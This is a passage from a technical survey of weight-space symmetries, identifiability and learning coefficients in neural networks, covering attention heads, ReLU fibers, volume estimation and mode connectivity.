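### Attention heads

Transformers have a further kind of symmetry. An attention head decides how much position i should draw on position j by computing a score. It multiplies the vector xᵢ by a query matrix Q and the vector xⱼ by a key matrix K, then takes the dot product of the results. Up to a fixed factor, the score is

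(Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀQᵀKxⱼ,

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. Only the product QᵀK matters. Let d be the length of the query and M any invertible d × d matrix. If we replace Q by MQ and K by (Mᵀ)⁻¹K, the product becomes QᵀMᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹K, which is QᵀK again. When Q and K both have rank d, these are the only replacements that preserve the product. M has d² entries, so the fiber gains d² dimensions.

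Each head also has a value matrix and an output matrix, which carry information from the chosen positions into the result. Again, only their product affects the output, which adds another d² free dimensions. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads with d = 64, so the two matrix pairs in each head give 144 × 2 × 4,096 = 1,179,648 free directions, about 1% of its 124 million weights. Its key biases can also change without affecting the output, because a key bias adds the same amount to all the scores that one position gives to the others, and softmax cancels that amount.

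Many newer language models use rotary position encoding, which greatly restricts M. This encoding divides the d coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair of the query and the key by an angle proportional to the position, at a different rate for each pair. If Rₜ is the combined rotation for a distance t, the score becomes xᵢᵀQᵀRₜKxⱼ with t = j − i. The replacement now preserves the score only if MᵀRₜ(Mᵀ)⁻¹ = Rₜ for every distance. Because the pairs rotate at different rates, M cannot mix them, and within a pair it can only rotate and rescale. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or d in total, so for d = 128 the query and key matrices have 128 free directions instead of 16,384. The values are not rotated, so they keep all 16,384 of theirs.

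These calculations show that matching products are sufficient for two heads to compute the same function. A full classification also requires the necessary conditions. Grillo and Montúfar cite *Equivariant neural functional networks for transformers* (Tran and colleagues, 2025) as a start on classifying the symmetries of transformers. For parameter symmetries in general, they refer to a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu, *Symmetry in neural network parameter spaces* (2025).

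### The fiber of a digit classifier

A ReLU classifier for MNIST digits with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and ten outputs has 784 × 128 + 128 × 10 = 101,632 connection weights and 138 biases, or 101,770 parameters in total. Grillo and Montúfar's formula gives its largest functional dimension as 101,770 − 128 = 101,642.

We can describe the whole fiber of a generic setting, meaning roughly one with no exact coincidences. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), Petzka and colleagues showed in 2020 that a generic ReLU network with one hidden layer has no equivalents beyond reordering and rescaling. If the digit classifier's weights are generic, its fiber therefore consists of 128! pieces (about 3.9 × 10^215), one for each ordering of the neurons. Each piece is a 128-dimensional family of rescalings, and no path inside the fiber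 connects one piece to another.

We can choose one representative of each fiber by rescaling every neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1, then sorting the neurons by bias. Two generic networks of this design compute the same function exactly when their rescaled, sorted weights match. So although the fiber has an enormous number of pieces, the function determines a lot about the inside of this network. For example, the claim that some neuron switches on across a particular boundary and raises the score for 7 is either true of every network in the fiber or false of every one. Whether that neuron is number 17 depends on the ordering, and whether its incoming weights are large depends on the scale.

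The result assumes that we know the function at every real-valued input, including images with negative brightness. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, a neuron with a large enough bias is on for every image. Raising its bias further then has the same effect as changing the output biases, so we cannot tell the two changes apart using only images with pixels in that range.

### Bends that cancel

Exact coincidences can create symmetries that have nothing to do with order or scale. For every number b,

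[x + b]₊ − [−x − b]₊ − b = x.

To the right of −b, only the first neuron is on, and it contributes x + b. To the left, only the second is on, and it contributes −(−x − b), which is also x + b. Each neuron bends the graph at −b, but the two bends cancel and leave a straight line that doesn't show where they were. In a network with one input, two ReLU neurons and a linear output, the fiber over f(x) = x therefore has three dimensions. Two come from rescaling, and the third comes from sliding b. GELU, an activation function common in transformers, satisfies the same identity, so sliding b can leave the function unchanged in GELU networks too.

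Bends can also leave a choice between separate alternatives, as in this equation:

[x]₊ + [y]₊ + [−x − y]₊ = [−x]₊ + [−y]₊ + [x + y]₊.

Since [z]₊ − [−z]₊ = z, the two sides differ by x + y − (x + y) = 0. Every neuron on the left is on exactly where its counterpart on the right is off, so descriptions of when these neurons are active would contradict each other even though the two networks compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar trace such ambiguities to outgoing and incoming weights whose products add up to zero. They cite an example from Ramakrishnan (2026), who classified the symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

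Cancelled bends help explain why functional dimension can vary along a fiber. For example, it is at least 4 at one setting that computes max(0, x + 1) and 2 at another. For the first setting, Grigsby and colleagues use [[x]₊ − [−x]₊ + 1]₊. The bends at 0 cancel, but a small change to the weights can stop them from cancelling, and the lines on either side of 0 can then change slope and position separately. The second setting is [[x + 1]₊ − [−x − 2]₊]₊. Its second inner neuron is on only for x below −2, where the outer ReLU outputs 0. Wherever the derivative exists, a small change to the weights at this setting can alter only the slope and position of one line.

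### Equal functions with different neighbours

Two settings in one fiber can also differ in which functions nearby settings compute. The neuron [ax + b]₊ outputs 0 for every x at both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (a, b) = (0, −1). From (0, 0), an arbitrarily small increase in b makes the output positive. But from (0, −1), sufficiently small changes to a and b leave the output at 0 for all x between −½ and ½.

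Grigsby and colleagues conclude that no symmetry takes one setting to the other. They define a symmetry as a continuous, reversible transformation of the whole weight space that preserves the function at every point. Such a transformation would have to carry the settings near one to settings near the other that compute the same functions, which is impossible here. Knowing all the symmetries of a network design is therefore not always enough to find every setting in a fiber. Two networks that behave identically may also respond differently to further training, because a small adjustment to one can produce functions that no small adjustment to the other can.

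### Most designs have identifiable settings

To recover the weights of a deep ReLU network from its function, we need to tell which layer each bend comes from. With two inputs, a neuron in the first hidden layer switches on across a straight line. A neuron in the second hidden layer switches along a path that bends where it crosses one of those lines, because the signals it receives change there. Take

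[[x]₊ + [y]₊ − 1]₊.

This output becomes positive along the line y = 1 where x is negative, along x + y = 1 where both are positive, and along x = 1 where y is negative. This path turns at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where it meets the axes, which are the boundaries of the two first-layer neurons. When two boundaries cross and all four arms are visible, the boundary that goes straight through belongs to the earlier layer. In this example, the output is 0 on one side of the path, which hides one arm at each crossing. The visible arm of the earlier boundary is then the one that does not border the region where the output is 0.

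Rolnick and Kording (2020), in *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks*, used this geometry to reconstruct weights. Their argument requires the boundaries of neighbouring layers to cross and to be visible in the output. It shows that no other setting with these properties computes the same function, but a setting without them might still do so. Phuong and Lampert (2020) ruled out all generic alternatives for some settings of networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, gave a construction for networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar point out that the crossings in that construction may not be visible, since a later layer can be switched off around them.

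Grillo and Montúfar prove that every ReLU design with at least two units in the input and in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weight settings. Their theorem rules out all alternatives to these settings, not just generic ones.

They first build a network whose boundaries they can control. They make the boundaries within each hidden layer almost parallel, so that a single boundary of the next layer can cross them all. They also keep at least one neuron in each layer on for every input in a chosen region, so that the layer's output still depends on the layers before it. Sufficiently small changes to the weights preserve these properties, so the construction gives an open set of weight settings.

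Next they rule out generic alternatives. If two generic settings compute the same function, both settings give the same visible bends and the same information about which boundary bends at each crossing. The second setting therefore also satisfies the conditions for reconstruction, and the reconstruction returns the same weights up to order and scale.

Counting dimensions shows that non-generic settings cannot compute every function from the construction. These settings form a set of lower dimension than weight space, even after allowing for reordering and rescaling, so the functions they compute also form a lower-dimensional family. Removing the settings from the construction whose functions are in that family leaves an open set of settings with no alternatives except reorderings and rescalings.

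Without the condition on width, a fiber can have many more dimensions than rescaling accounts for. Grigsby and colleagues study chains with one neuron per layer and a ReLU after each. The graph of such a chain's function has at most one sloping stretch, with flat stretches beside it, so four numbers describe the function however long the chain is. A chain of 100 layers has 200 parameters, so its fibers have dimension at least 196 wherever the dimension rule applies. Rescaling accounts for only 99 of those dimensions. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some designs with a one-neuron layer have no identifiable settings.

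### Redundancy without spare neurons

Grillo and Montúfar show that networks can have hidden symmetries even without spare neurons. Any design with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer and at least four in the last hidden layer has an open set of weight settings that are minimal but not identifiable.

Suppose two neurons in the last hidden layer have only positive incoming weights and positive biases. Their inputs come from an earlier ReLU layer and are never negative, so both neurons are always on and their ReLUs have no effect. Let W contain their incoming weights and biases, and U their outgoing weights. The pair contributes UW to the output. As with queries and keys, we can replace W by MW and U by UM⁻¹ for any 2 × 2 matrix M close enough to the identity to keep W positive. Two of the four dimensions of M only rescale the neurons, and the other two are new. Yet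 one always-on neuron could not replace the pair, because it could pass on only one combination of the inputs and the pair passes on two independent ones.

Grillo and Montúfar count only these two directions, but there are two more, because we can raise the bias of an always-on neuron and lower the output biases to compensate. The total of four agrees with the formula of Gegenfurtner and colleagues, which gives k² extra dimensions for k always-on neurons when k is smaller than the number of units in the layers on either side. The difference affects the proof that no neuron is superfluous, which compares the dimension of this family of functions with that of the functions smaller networks can compute. With four extra directions, the comparison still works if the two layers next to each hidden layer have at least five units in total. Networks of ordinary size meet this condition, but the narrowest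 ones need a separate argument.

One network design can therefore have a region of weight settings where the function determines the weights up to order and scale, and another region where it doesn't. In networks with polynomial activation functions, however, if one generic setting is identifiable, all generic settings are.

### A complete answer for two hidden layers

Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe every generic setting in the fiber of a generic network with two hidden layers, provided that the first hidden layer has no more neurons than the input has numbers. They call this a three-layer bottleneck network, counting the output layer. The fibers include a kind of redundancy that neither hidden layer has by itself. These three networks compute the same function of x and y:

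- [[x]₊ − [y]₊ − 1]₊
- [[x + t]₊ − [y]₊ − 1 − t]₊, for any t ≥ −1
- [[x − y]₊ − [−y]₊ − 1]₊

The output is positive only where x exceeds 1, so the function doesn't show that a neuron in the top network switches on at x = 0. The middle version moves that boundary to x = −t and adjusts the next bias to compensate. The bottom version changes what the neuron responds to, so "this neuron responds only to x" is true of the top network but false of the bottom one, even though both give the same output for every input.

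In general, a second-layer neuron hides the boundary of a first-layer neuron if it gives that neuron a positive weight, gives all the others negative weights and has a negative bias. If every neuron in the second hidden layer hides the same boundary, the boundary can slide without changing the function. It can also change direction, as in the bottom network, but only when the second hidden layer has a single neuron. With two or more, the function has at least two visible boundaries parallel to the hidden one, which fix its direction.

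To find out whether a generic network of this type is identifiable, we only need the signs of the weights and biases that enter the second hidden layer. With at least two neurons in the first hidden layer, identifiability fails exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. It is never on, so its weights can change freely.
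- Some neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It is always on, so its bias can trade off against the output biases.
- All the neurons hide the boundary of the same first-layer neuron.

The bottleneck makes such a simple test possible. When the first hidden layer is no wider than the input, with generic weights it can produce every combination of non-negative activations, so the function shows how the second hidden layer responds to all of them. A wider first layer produces only some combinations, spread over many flat pieces, and the authors expect the number of cases to grow exponentially.

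We can use the test to calculate how common identifiable settings are. All combinations of signs take up equal shares of a ball around the origin of weight space. If the two hidden layers have n₁ and n₂ neurons, the identifiable share is

(1 − 2^(−n₁))^n₂ − n₁·2^(−n₂(n₁+1)).

| Inputs and hidden layers | Identifiable share of the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 inputs, then 2 and 1 neurons | 50% |
| 784 inputs, then 4 and 64 neurons | about 1.6% |
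| 784 inputs, then 128 and 64 neurons | all but about 2 × 10⁻³⁷ |

A neuron with four incoming weights and a bias has a fair chance of all five signs agreeing, and among 64 such neurons this almost certainly happens at least once. For a neuron with 128 incoming weights, it almost never happens by chance.

The description of the fibers also gives an algorithm for deciding whether two generic settings of such a network compute the same function. The algorithm uses the signs to determine what kind of fiber the first setting has, then checks whether the second setting satisfies the equations and inequalities that define that fiber. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the network. Running both networks on test inputs is a weaker method, because it can reveal a difference but cannot by itself prove that there is none.

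Checking a deep ReLU network two layers at a time can miss hidden symmetries. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that a network with three hidden layers can have them even if each pair of consecutive hidden layers is identifiable on its own. The later layers receive only the signals that the earlier ones can produce, so differences that would appear on other inputs can stay hidden.

### What "generic" and "open set" mean for a trained network

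An open set contains, along with each weight setting, all settings close enough to it. The identifiable settings in it are therefore not isolated, and the set has positive volume. But that volume may be tiny, and the existence theorem does not show that a trained network lies in the set. Grillo and Montúfar list the size of the identifiable set as an open problem for deep ReLU networks in general. Any test provides the function's values at only finitely many inputs, and they also leave open what we can recover from those values.

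"Generic" is a stronger claim about volume. A non-generic setting satisfies at least one equation from a finite list, such as one that holds when three boundaries in a plane meet at a point. The non-generic settings together have zero volume, so drawing every weight at random from a continuous distribution gives a generic setting with probability one. Neither of the 2026 papers proves that training also ends at a generic setting. Many networks start with all their biases at exactly 0, which sends every first-layer boundary through the origin. Training usually moves the biases away from 0, but pruning sets other weights to exactly 0, and low-precision arithmetic makes exact ties more likely.

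A generic network is not necessarily identifiable either, because generic networks can have neurons that are always on or never on. The shares in the table assume that all signs are equally likely, but we have no reason to expect this in a trained network. If the network has the right shape, we can check its actual signs in one pass through the weights of the second hidden layer.

Identifiability is also an exact notion, and a very small difference between functions can be all that fixes a weight. Separate the two cancelling bends from the earlier example by a small distance δ:

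f(x) = [x + b]₊ − [−x − b − δ]₊ − b.

This function equals x to the right of −b and x + δ to the left of −b − δ, with a short flat stretch in between. The setting is identifiable from the exact function, because the two neurons switch at the ends of the flat stretch. But if δ is one millionth, moving b from −1 to 1 changes no output by more than one millionth, so anyone who measures the outputs to five decimal places has almost no chance of finding b.

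## How much of weight space gives nearly the same predictions?

Once we allow small differences between outputs, a list of symmetries no longer describes all the weights that fit. We measure the volume of this larger set, the approximate fiber, to see how much of weight space it takes up.

### Volume under a distribution

The set of weights that give nearly the same predictions often has infinite volume. In the network f(x) = abx, the settings whose slope ab is within 0.01 of 6 form an endless band along the hyperbola ab = 6. The band gets narrower, but too slowly for its area to be finite. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, ran into the same problem with a digit classifier. Several pixels were never used in their validation images, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing a prediction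 on those images.

To get a finite answer, we choose a probability distribution over weight settings. The volume of a set is then the probability that a random draw from the distribution lands in it. Two common choices are a uniform distribution over a box and the Gaussian that supplies a network's starting weights before training. The choice matters a great deal, even for the two-weight network:

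| Distribution of a and b | Share of settings with ab between −0.01 and 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 5.6% |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 1 | 3.6% |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 | 79% |

The set is the same in every row. Honavar and colleagues make the same point about exact fibers, whose size has a numerical value only relative to a chosen reference measure. So the claim that one behaviour fills more of weight space than another is incomplete without a specified distribution.

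### How fast the volume shrinks

Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Watanabe showed that for small ε, under fairly general conditions,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), λ is always a rational number and m a positive whole number. If m = 1, halving an already small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so we need λ more bits to specify the weights. A smaller λ means more volume remains at small tolerances. The standard conditions, which are sufficient but not necessary, include a real-analytic loss, which ReLU networks may lack.

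Two losses on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1 show the effects of λ and m. The first, (ab)², is the squared error of f(x) = abx at x = 1 when the correct output is 0. The second, a² + b², is the squared error of a model whose two outputs, a and b, should both be 0. We use the uniform distribution on the square and set ε = 0.0001.

For (ab)², the product ab must lie between −0.01 and 0.01. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, every b qualifies if a is at most 0.01, and b must be below 0.01/a if a is larger. Integrating over a gives 0.01 + 0.01·ln 100 ≈ 0.056. The other quarters are mirror images, so about 5.6% of the square qualifies. For a² + b², the qualifying settings form a disc of radius 0.01, which covers about 0.008% of the square, so the first set is about 700 times as large.

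Most of the difference comes from the zero-loss sets. Both weights have to be nearly right for the loss a² + b², which is zero only at one point, but only one has to be nearly right near an axis for the loss (ab)², which is zero on both axes. The loss a² is zero only on the line a = 0, and the low-loss band around that line covers 1% of the square. Two such bands would cover about 2%, and the remaining 3.6% comes from the crossing, where both factors are small and their product is therefore small over a wide area. The band around the a-axis extends 0.01 to either side at the edge of the square, where a = 1, but 0.1 to either side at a = 0.1.

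The exact area for (ab)² is 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so its leading term is 2·ε^(1/2)·ln(1/ε), with λ = ½ and m = 2. The exponent ½ comes from the lines, and the logarithm comes from their crossing. The area for a² + b² is πε, with λ = 1 and m = 1. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the shares are 0.10% for (ab)² and 0.0000008% for a² + b², and their ratio has grown from 700 to 130,000.

By contrast, the fiber over slope ½ consists of smooth curves that do not cross. At the same tolerance, 0.0001, the band around it covers only about 0.7% of the square. The fiber also has λ = ½, but m = 1.

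For more complicated losses, Watanabe changes coordinates until the loss becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)·…, times a factor that doesn't vanish. The change of coordinates also multiplies small volumes by a product u₁^(h₁)·u₂^(h₂)·…. Each coordinate with k above 0 gives a value (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest value is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. The loss (ab)² already has the right form, with h = 0 and k = 1 for both weights, so λ = ½ and m = 2. For a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

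Suitable coordinates always exist, but finding them is hard. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for every polynomial loss with two weights, with an explicit limit on the number of steps. No comparable algorithm is available for ordinary neural networks with millions of weights.

### What the exponent measures

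If the loss rises quadratically in every direction from an isolated minimum, λ is half the number of weights. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a network with N weights in which N_free directions don't affect the loss. If the loss is quadratic in the rest, then λ = (N − N_free)/2. In the earlier example of Cooper's theorem, the exact fits have dimension 990,000 in a space of a million weights. The learning coefficient of the training loss is then 5,000, compared with 500,000 for an isolated minimum.

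This count fails where the zero-loss set crosses itself. At the origin, all second derivatives of (ab)² are 0, so the quadratic approximation suggests that neither weight matters. But the true λ there is ½, so the weights do matter.

One advantage of the learning coefficient over volume is that it doesn't depend on the choice of distribution, as long as the density is smooth and positive near the minimum. Lau and colleagues prove that it also stays the same under a smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Such a change multiplies small volumes near a point by a factor between two positive constants, which can alter c in the formula but not λ or m.

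The volume of nearby weight settings that give nearly the same predictions can vary even along a fiber. In the two-weight network, both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give slope 1. The band of slopes between 0.99 and 1.01 is about 0.014 wide at (1, 1) but only 0.002 wide at (10, 0.1), because changes to b have a larger effect there. The volume measured near a trained network therefore depends on its particular weights, and another network with the same function may have a different volume.

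The learning coefficient is the same at these two points, but it can vary along a fiber. Suppose a network has outputs abx and acx, which should both be 0. Near (a, b, c) = (0, 1, 1), only a has to stay near 0, so λ = ½. Near (1, 0, 0), both b and c have to stay near 0, so λ = 1. Both settings compute the zero function, so the function alone does not, in general, determine how much the weights can vary while giving nearly the same predictions.

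Researchers define λ at a particular setting by counting only the volume within a ball around it, and call this value the local learning coefficient. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the ball cannot increase λ, because the region with the most volume at small tolerances dominates. In the last example, a small ball around (1, 0, 0) gives λ = 1, but a ball large enough to reach the plane a = 0 gives λ = ½.

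The training loss is also a poor choice of observation for interpretability because, unless a network fits its data perfectly, other networks can reach the same average loss with different errors. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between a setting's outputs and those of the trained network on the training inputs. It is zero exactly on the fiber over the trained network's outputs. Its learning coefficient is at least as large as that of the training loss, because fewer settings nearly match the trained network's outputs than nearly match its training loss.

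They also define λ(ε) as the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at a chosen tolerance ε, instead of taking the limit as ε goes to zero, because small differences between networks may be noise. For the behavioral loss, they call twice this slope the "effective parameter count". For (ab)² at ε = 0.0001, the slope is 0.41, so the two weights have an effective parameter count of 0.82.

λ(ε) can change with the tolerance ε. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example in which a single weight w has loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. At large tolerances the w⁴ term dominates and λ(ε) is ¼, but at small ones the c²w² term dominates and λ(ε) is ½. The change happens where the two terms are equal, at w = c. The loss there is 2c⁴, or 0.0002 when c = 0.1 (the paper puts the change at c^(1/4)). Bushnaq and colleagues leave the choice of tolerance open, and suggest that for models trained from different random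 seeds it might match the variation between those models.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing a trained network and measuring how much its loss rises. They sample weight settings w near the trained weights w*, with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the average loss on n data points. The first term favours low loss and the second keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, with β = 1/ln n. For a million data points, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of 724.

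The estimate follows from the volume formula. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the volume at a loss of about ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Averaging ε over this volume, weighted by exp(−nβε), gives an average rise in loss of λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ returns λ. The pull towards w* complicates this argument, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the localised version converges to the true λ when γ is suitably chosen.

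They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from w*, each step moves the weights towards lower loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. In their main experiments, they discard the first 90% of the steps, which give the sampler time to settle.

The estimates were tested on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, because their exact learning coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights, and each estimate for the largest networks took 50,000 sampling steps. This is good evidence that the method scales to large networks, but deep linear networks have a much simpler geometry than ordinary ones.

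The true values are unknown for ResNet18, an image classifier, so only comparisons between estimates are informative. Training with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the same estimator to transformers, with a sampler that adapts its step size to each weight.

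According to Lau and colleagues, the sampler gives too low an estimate if its steps are too small or too few, and gives too high an estimate or breaks down numerically if they are too large. The estimate can also be negative if the sampler moves to weights with a lower loss than w*. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) documents samplers moving to a different, lower-loss solution partway through a run. Smaller steps helped, but required longer runs.

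Raising nβ keeps the sampler closer to w*, which reduces bias but makes the estimates noisier, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains. No theorem guarantees that SGLD converges in these applications, and convergence is difficult to check when the true value is unknown.

### Estimating the volume itself

The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume shrinks as the loss tolerance shrinks, but not how large the volume is. Multiplying a loss by a million leaves λ unchanged, although far fewer weight settings then fall within any small tolerance. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume directly, as the probability that a random draw from the initialization distribution lands near a trained network and behaves like it.

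They measure differences in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q, this is the average of ln(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, measured in nats. It is zero only if the distributions agree. A setting of the weights counts as similar if its predictions diverge from those of the trained network by less than 0.01 nats on average. The neighbourhood consists of all settings reachable from the trained weights in a straight line without exceeding that limit.

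The method picks random directions and searches along each for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. In a space of n dimensions, the plain volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. To measure volume under the Gaussian distribution, the method replaces rⁿ with an integral of the Gaussian density along each line.

The large exponent makes it hard to estimate the volume by sampling directions. For a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% farther contributes about 10²¹ times as much volume. Nearly all the volume therefore comes from rare, long directions that a practical sample will miss. In a 4,810-dimensional ellipsoid, for example, half the axes might extend 1 unit from the centre and the other half 100 units. A random direction has a component along every axis, and the short axes limit how far it can go, so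 almost every direction reaches the boundary at about 1.4 units. But a ball with the same volume would have a radius of 10 units, so an estimate from typical directions would be too small by a factor of about 10⁴⁰⁸⁶.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error with importance sampling. They sample more often from directions in which behaviour changes slowly, and correct for this in the average. They find these directions using gradient information that Adam, a common training algorithm, already records for each weight. The estimates are correct on average, so any one of them is very unlikely to exceed the true volume by a large factor. The largest estimate is therefore generally the most accurate, and each one works in practice as a lower bound.

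The method was applied to the digit classifier, a ConvNeXt image network with 3.4 million weights, and Pythia 31M, a small language model. For Pythia, predictions were compared on 20 text sequences. The estimated probability of randomly drawing a network from Pythia's neighbourhood is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

This probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, but storing 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes only about 1.0 billion. The true neighbourhood may therefore be much larger than the estimate, or training may have moved the weights to values that the initialization distribution rarely produces. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

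A straight-line neighbourhood also leaves out much of an approximate fiber. In the two-weight network, the line tangent to the hyperbola ab = 1 at (1, 1) leaves the band of slopes between 0.99 and 1.01 once a has changed by 0.1, but the band continues along the whole curve. The neighbourhood also leaves out reordered copies of the network, but these make little difference on this scale, because the 128! orderings of the larger digit classifier described earlier would add only about 215 powers of ten.

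Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. Volume generally fell during training, as the networks learned more specific functions. Scherlis and Belrose also trained a "poisoned" ConvNeXt to fit its training data but perform badly on a separate set of images. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, but smaller after about 30,000 steps, around when the loss on ordinary validation images and the loss on the separate set diverged strongly. This fits the idea that functions that generalise well take up more volume, though results from a few networks can't establish it. It is a separate question whether training finds functions nearly in proportion to their volume, as *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* suggests.

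One result seems to conflict with the theory of learning coefficients. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance ε for Pythia, log V(ε) rose with log ε at a slope of about n/2, as it would if every weight affected the predictions. Estimates of the learning coefficient are normally well below this limit. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the KL divergence may have fewer flat directions than the training loss, or that the Gaussian distribution may cut off the flat directions.

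The sampling alone could also produce this slope. For the loss a² in the plane, almost every random direction crosses the line a = 0 at an angle, so r is proportional to √ε and r² to ε. Any small sample then gives a slope of 1, but the true area within the square is proportional to √ε, which gives a slope of ½. So the measured slope is weak evidence that a network has few free directions.

### Splitting a divergence between behaviour and weights

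Volume under a distribution also appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomly drawn networks on new data. It compares a distribution P over weights, chosen before seeing the data, with a distribution Q chosen afterwards. The bound gets looser as the KL divergence of Q from P, KL(Q‖P), increases. If Q is P restricted to some set of weights, the divergence is ln(1/v), where v is the volume of that set under P.

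Honavar and colleagues split this divergence exactly into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = divergence between the distributions over behaviours + average divergence within fibers.

The first part compares how much probability Q and P give to each behaviour. The second compares how they distribute that probability among the weight settings in each fiber, averaged over the behaviours that Q produces. The split holds for any definition of behaviour that satisfies mild technical conditions, provided the total is finite.

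Suppose there are four equally likely weight settings, of which three compute a function f and one computes g. After training, Q puts all its probability on one of the three. The total divergence is ln 4, because Q has narrowed four equally likely settings down to one. The probability of f has risen from ¾ to 1, which accounts for ln(4/3). Within the fiber of f, Q has narrowed three equally likely settings down to one, which accounts for ln 3. So

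ln 4 = ln(4/3) + ln 3, or 1.386 = 0.288 + 1.099 after rounding.

About 79% of the divergence in this example concerns which weights compute f and has no effect on predictions. If Q spread its probability evenly over the three settings that compute f, this part would be 0. Honavar and colleagues prove more generally that, among all distributions that give the same probabilities to behaviours, the total divergence is smallest for the one that has the same conditional probabilities as P within each fiber. If Q had put all its probability on the only setting that computes g, the whole divergence of ln 4 would have concerned behaviour.

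For a layer of h neurons, Honavar and colleagues estimate that reordering contributes about ln(h!) to the second part if P weights all orderings equally and Q favours one. For 128 neurons, this is about 496 nats. The bound divides the divergence by the number of training examples, so with MNIST's 60,000 training images, reordering contributes about 0.008. For a classifier with no training errors, this would loosen the bound on its error rate by at most about 0.8 percentage points. Removing this contribution would tighten the bound slightly without changing how well the networks predict.

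The split still depends on the choice of distribution, because P determines the volume of each fiber. It also doesn't make the volumes easier to compute. With real-valued weights, an exact function often has probability zero under P, so a finite answer for a single behaviour usually requires defining behaviour more coarsely, for example as the list of predicted classes on a test set.

### Curved paths between solutions

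A low-loss set of a given volume might be one connected region or many separate ones. In 2018, groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler independently found that curved paths of low loss connect separately trained image classifiers. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that Garipov's group could join almost any pair of solutions they tried.

This is consistent with exact fibers having, as described earlier, what can be an enormous number of disconnected pieces. A path of low loss can pass through many different functions, while a path inside an exact fiber has to keep the same function throughout. Spare neurons can also connect pieces of a fiber that would otherwise be separate.

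For example, the fiber over |x| in the seven-weight network has two pieces, because swapping the neurons [x]₊ and [−x]₊ requires a jump. If we add a third middle neuron with an outgoing weight of 0, we can turn it into a copy of [x]₊ without affecting the output, then gradually transfer the first neuron's outgoing weight to it. The first neuron is then unused, so it can become a copy of [−x]₊ and take over from the second in the same way. This frees the second neuron to become [x]₊ and take over from the third. The first two neurons have now swapped places, and the network has computed |x| throughout.

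The existence of a path says little about volume, because a path is one-dimensional and the low-loss region around it could be very narrow.

### Straight paths after matching

The straight path in weight space between two independently trained networks usually passes through weights that give very different predictions. For example, consider two networks that each add the outputs of two ReLU neurons. One has the neurons [x]₊ and [−x]₊, and the other has the same neurons in reverse order, so both compute |x|. Halfway between them, each neuron's incoming weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the network outputs 0 everywhere. If we first reorder the neurons in one network, the two weight settings coincide and the path between them always computes |x|.

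*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) identifies two situations in which straight low-loss paths between networks are common: when the networks shared an early part of their training, and when someone has matched them using symmetries. Frankle and colleagues studied the first situation in 2020. Entezari and colleagues developed the matching approach in 2021, and in 2022 Ainsworth and colleagues introduced Git Re-Basin, a practical method for matching the neurons of two networks. These matching methods worked mainly by reordering neurons.

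Reordering alone is not enough for transformers, because their attention heads also have the continuous symmetries described earlier. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) applies a broader set of symmetries before drawing the straight path. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extends the approach to much larger models.

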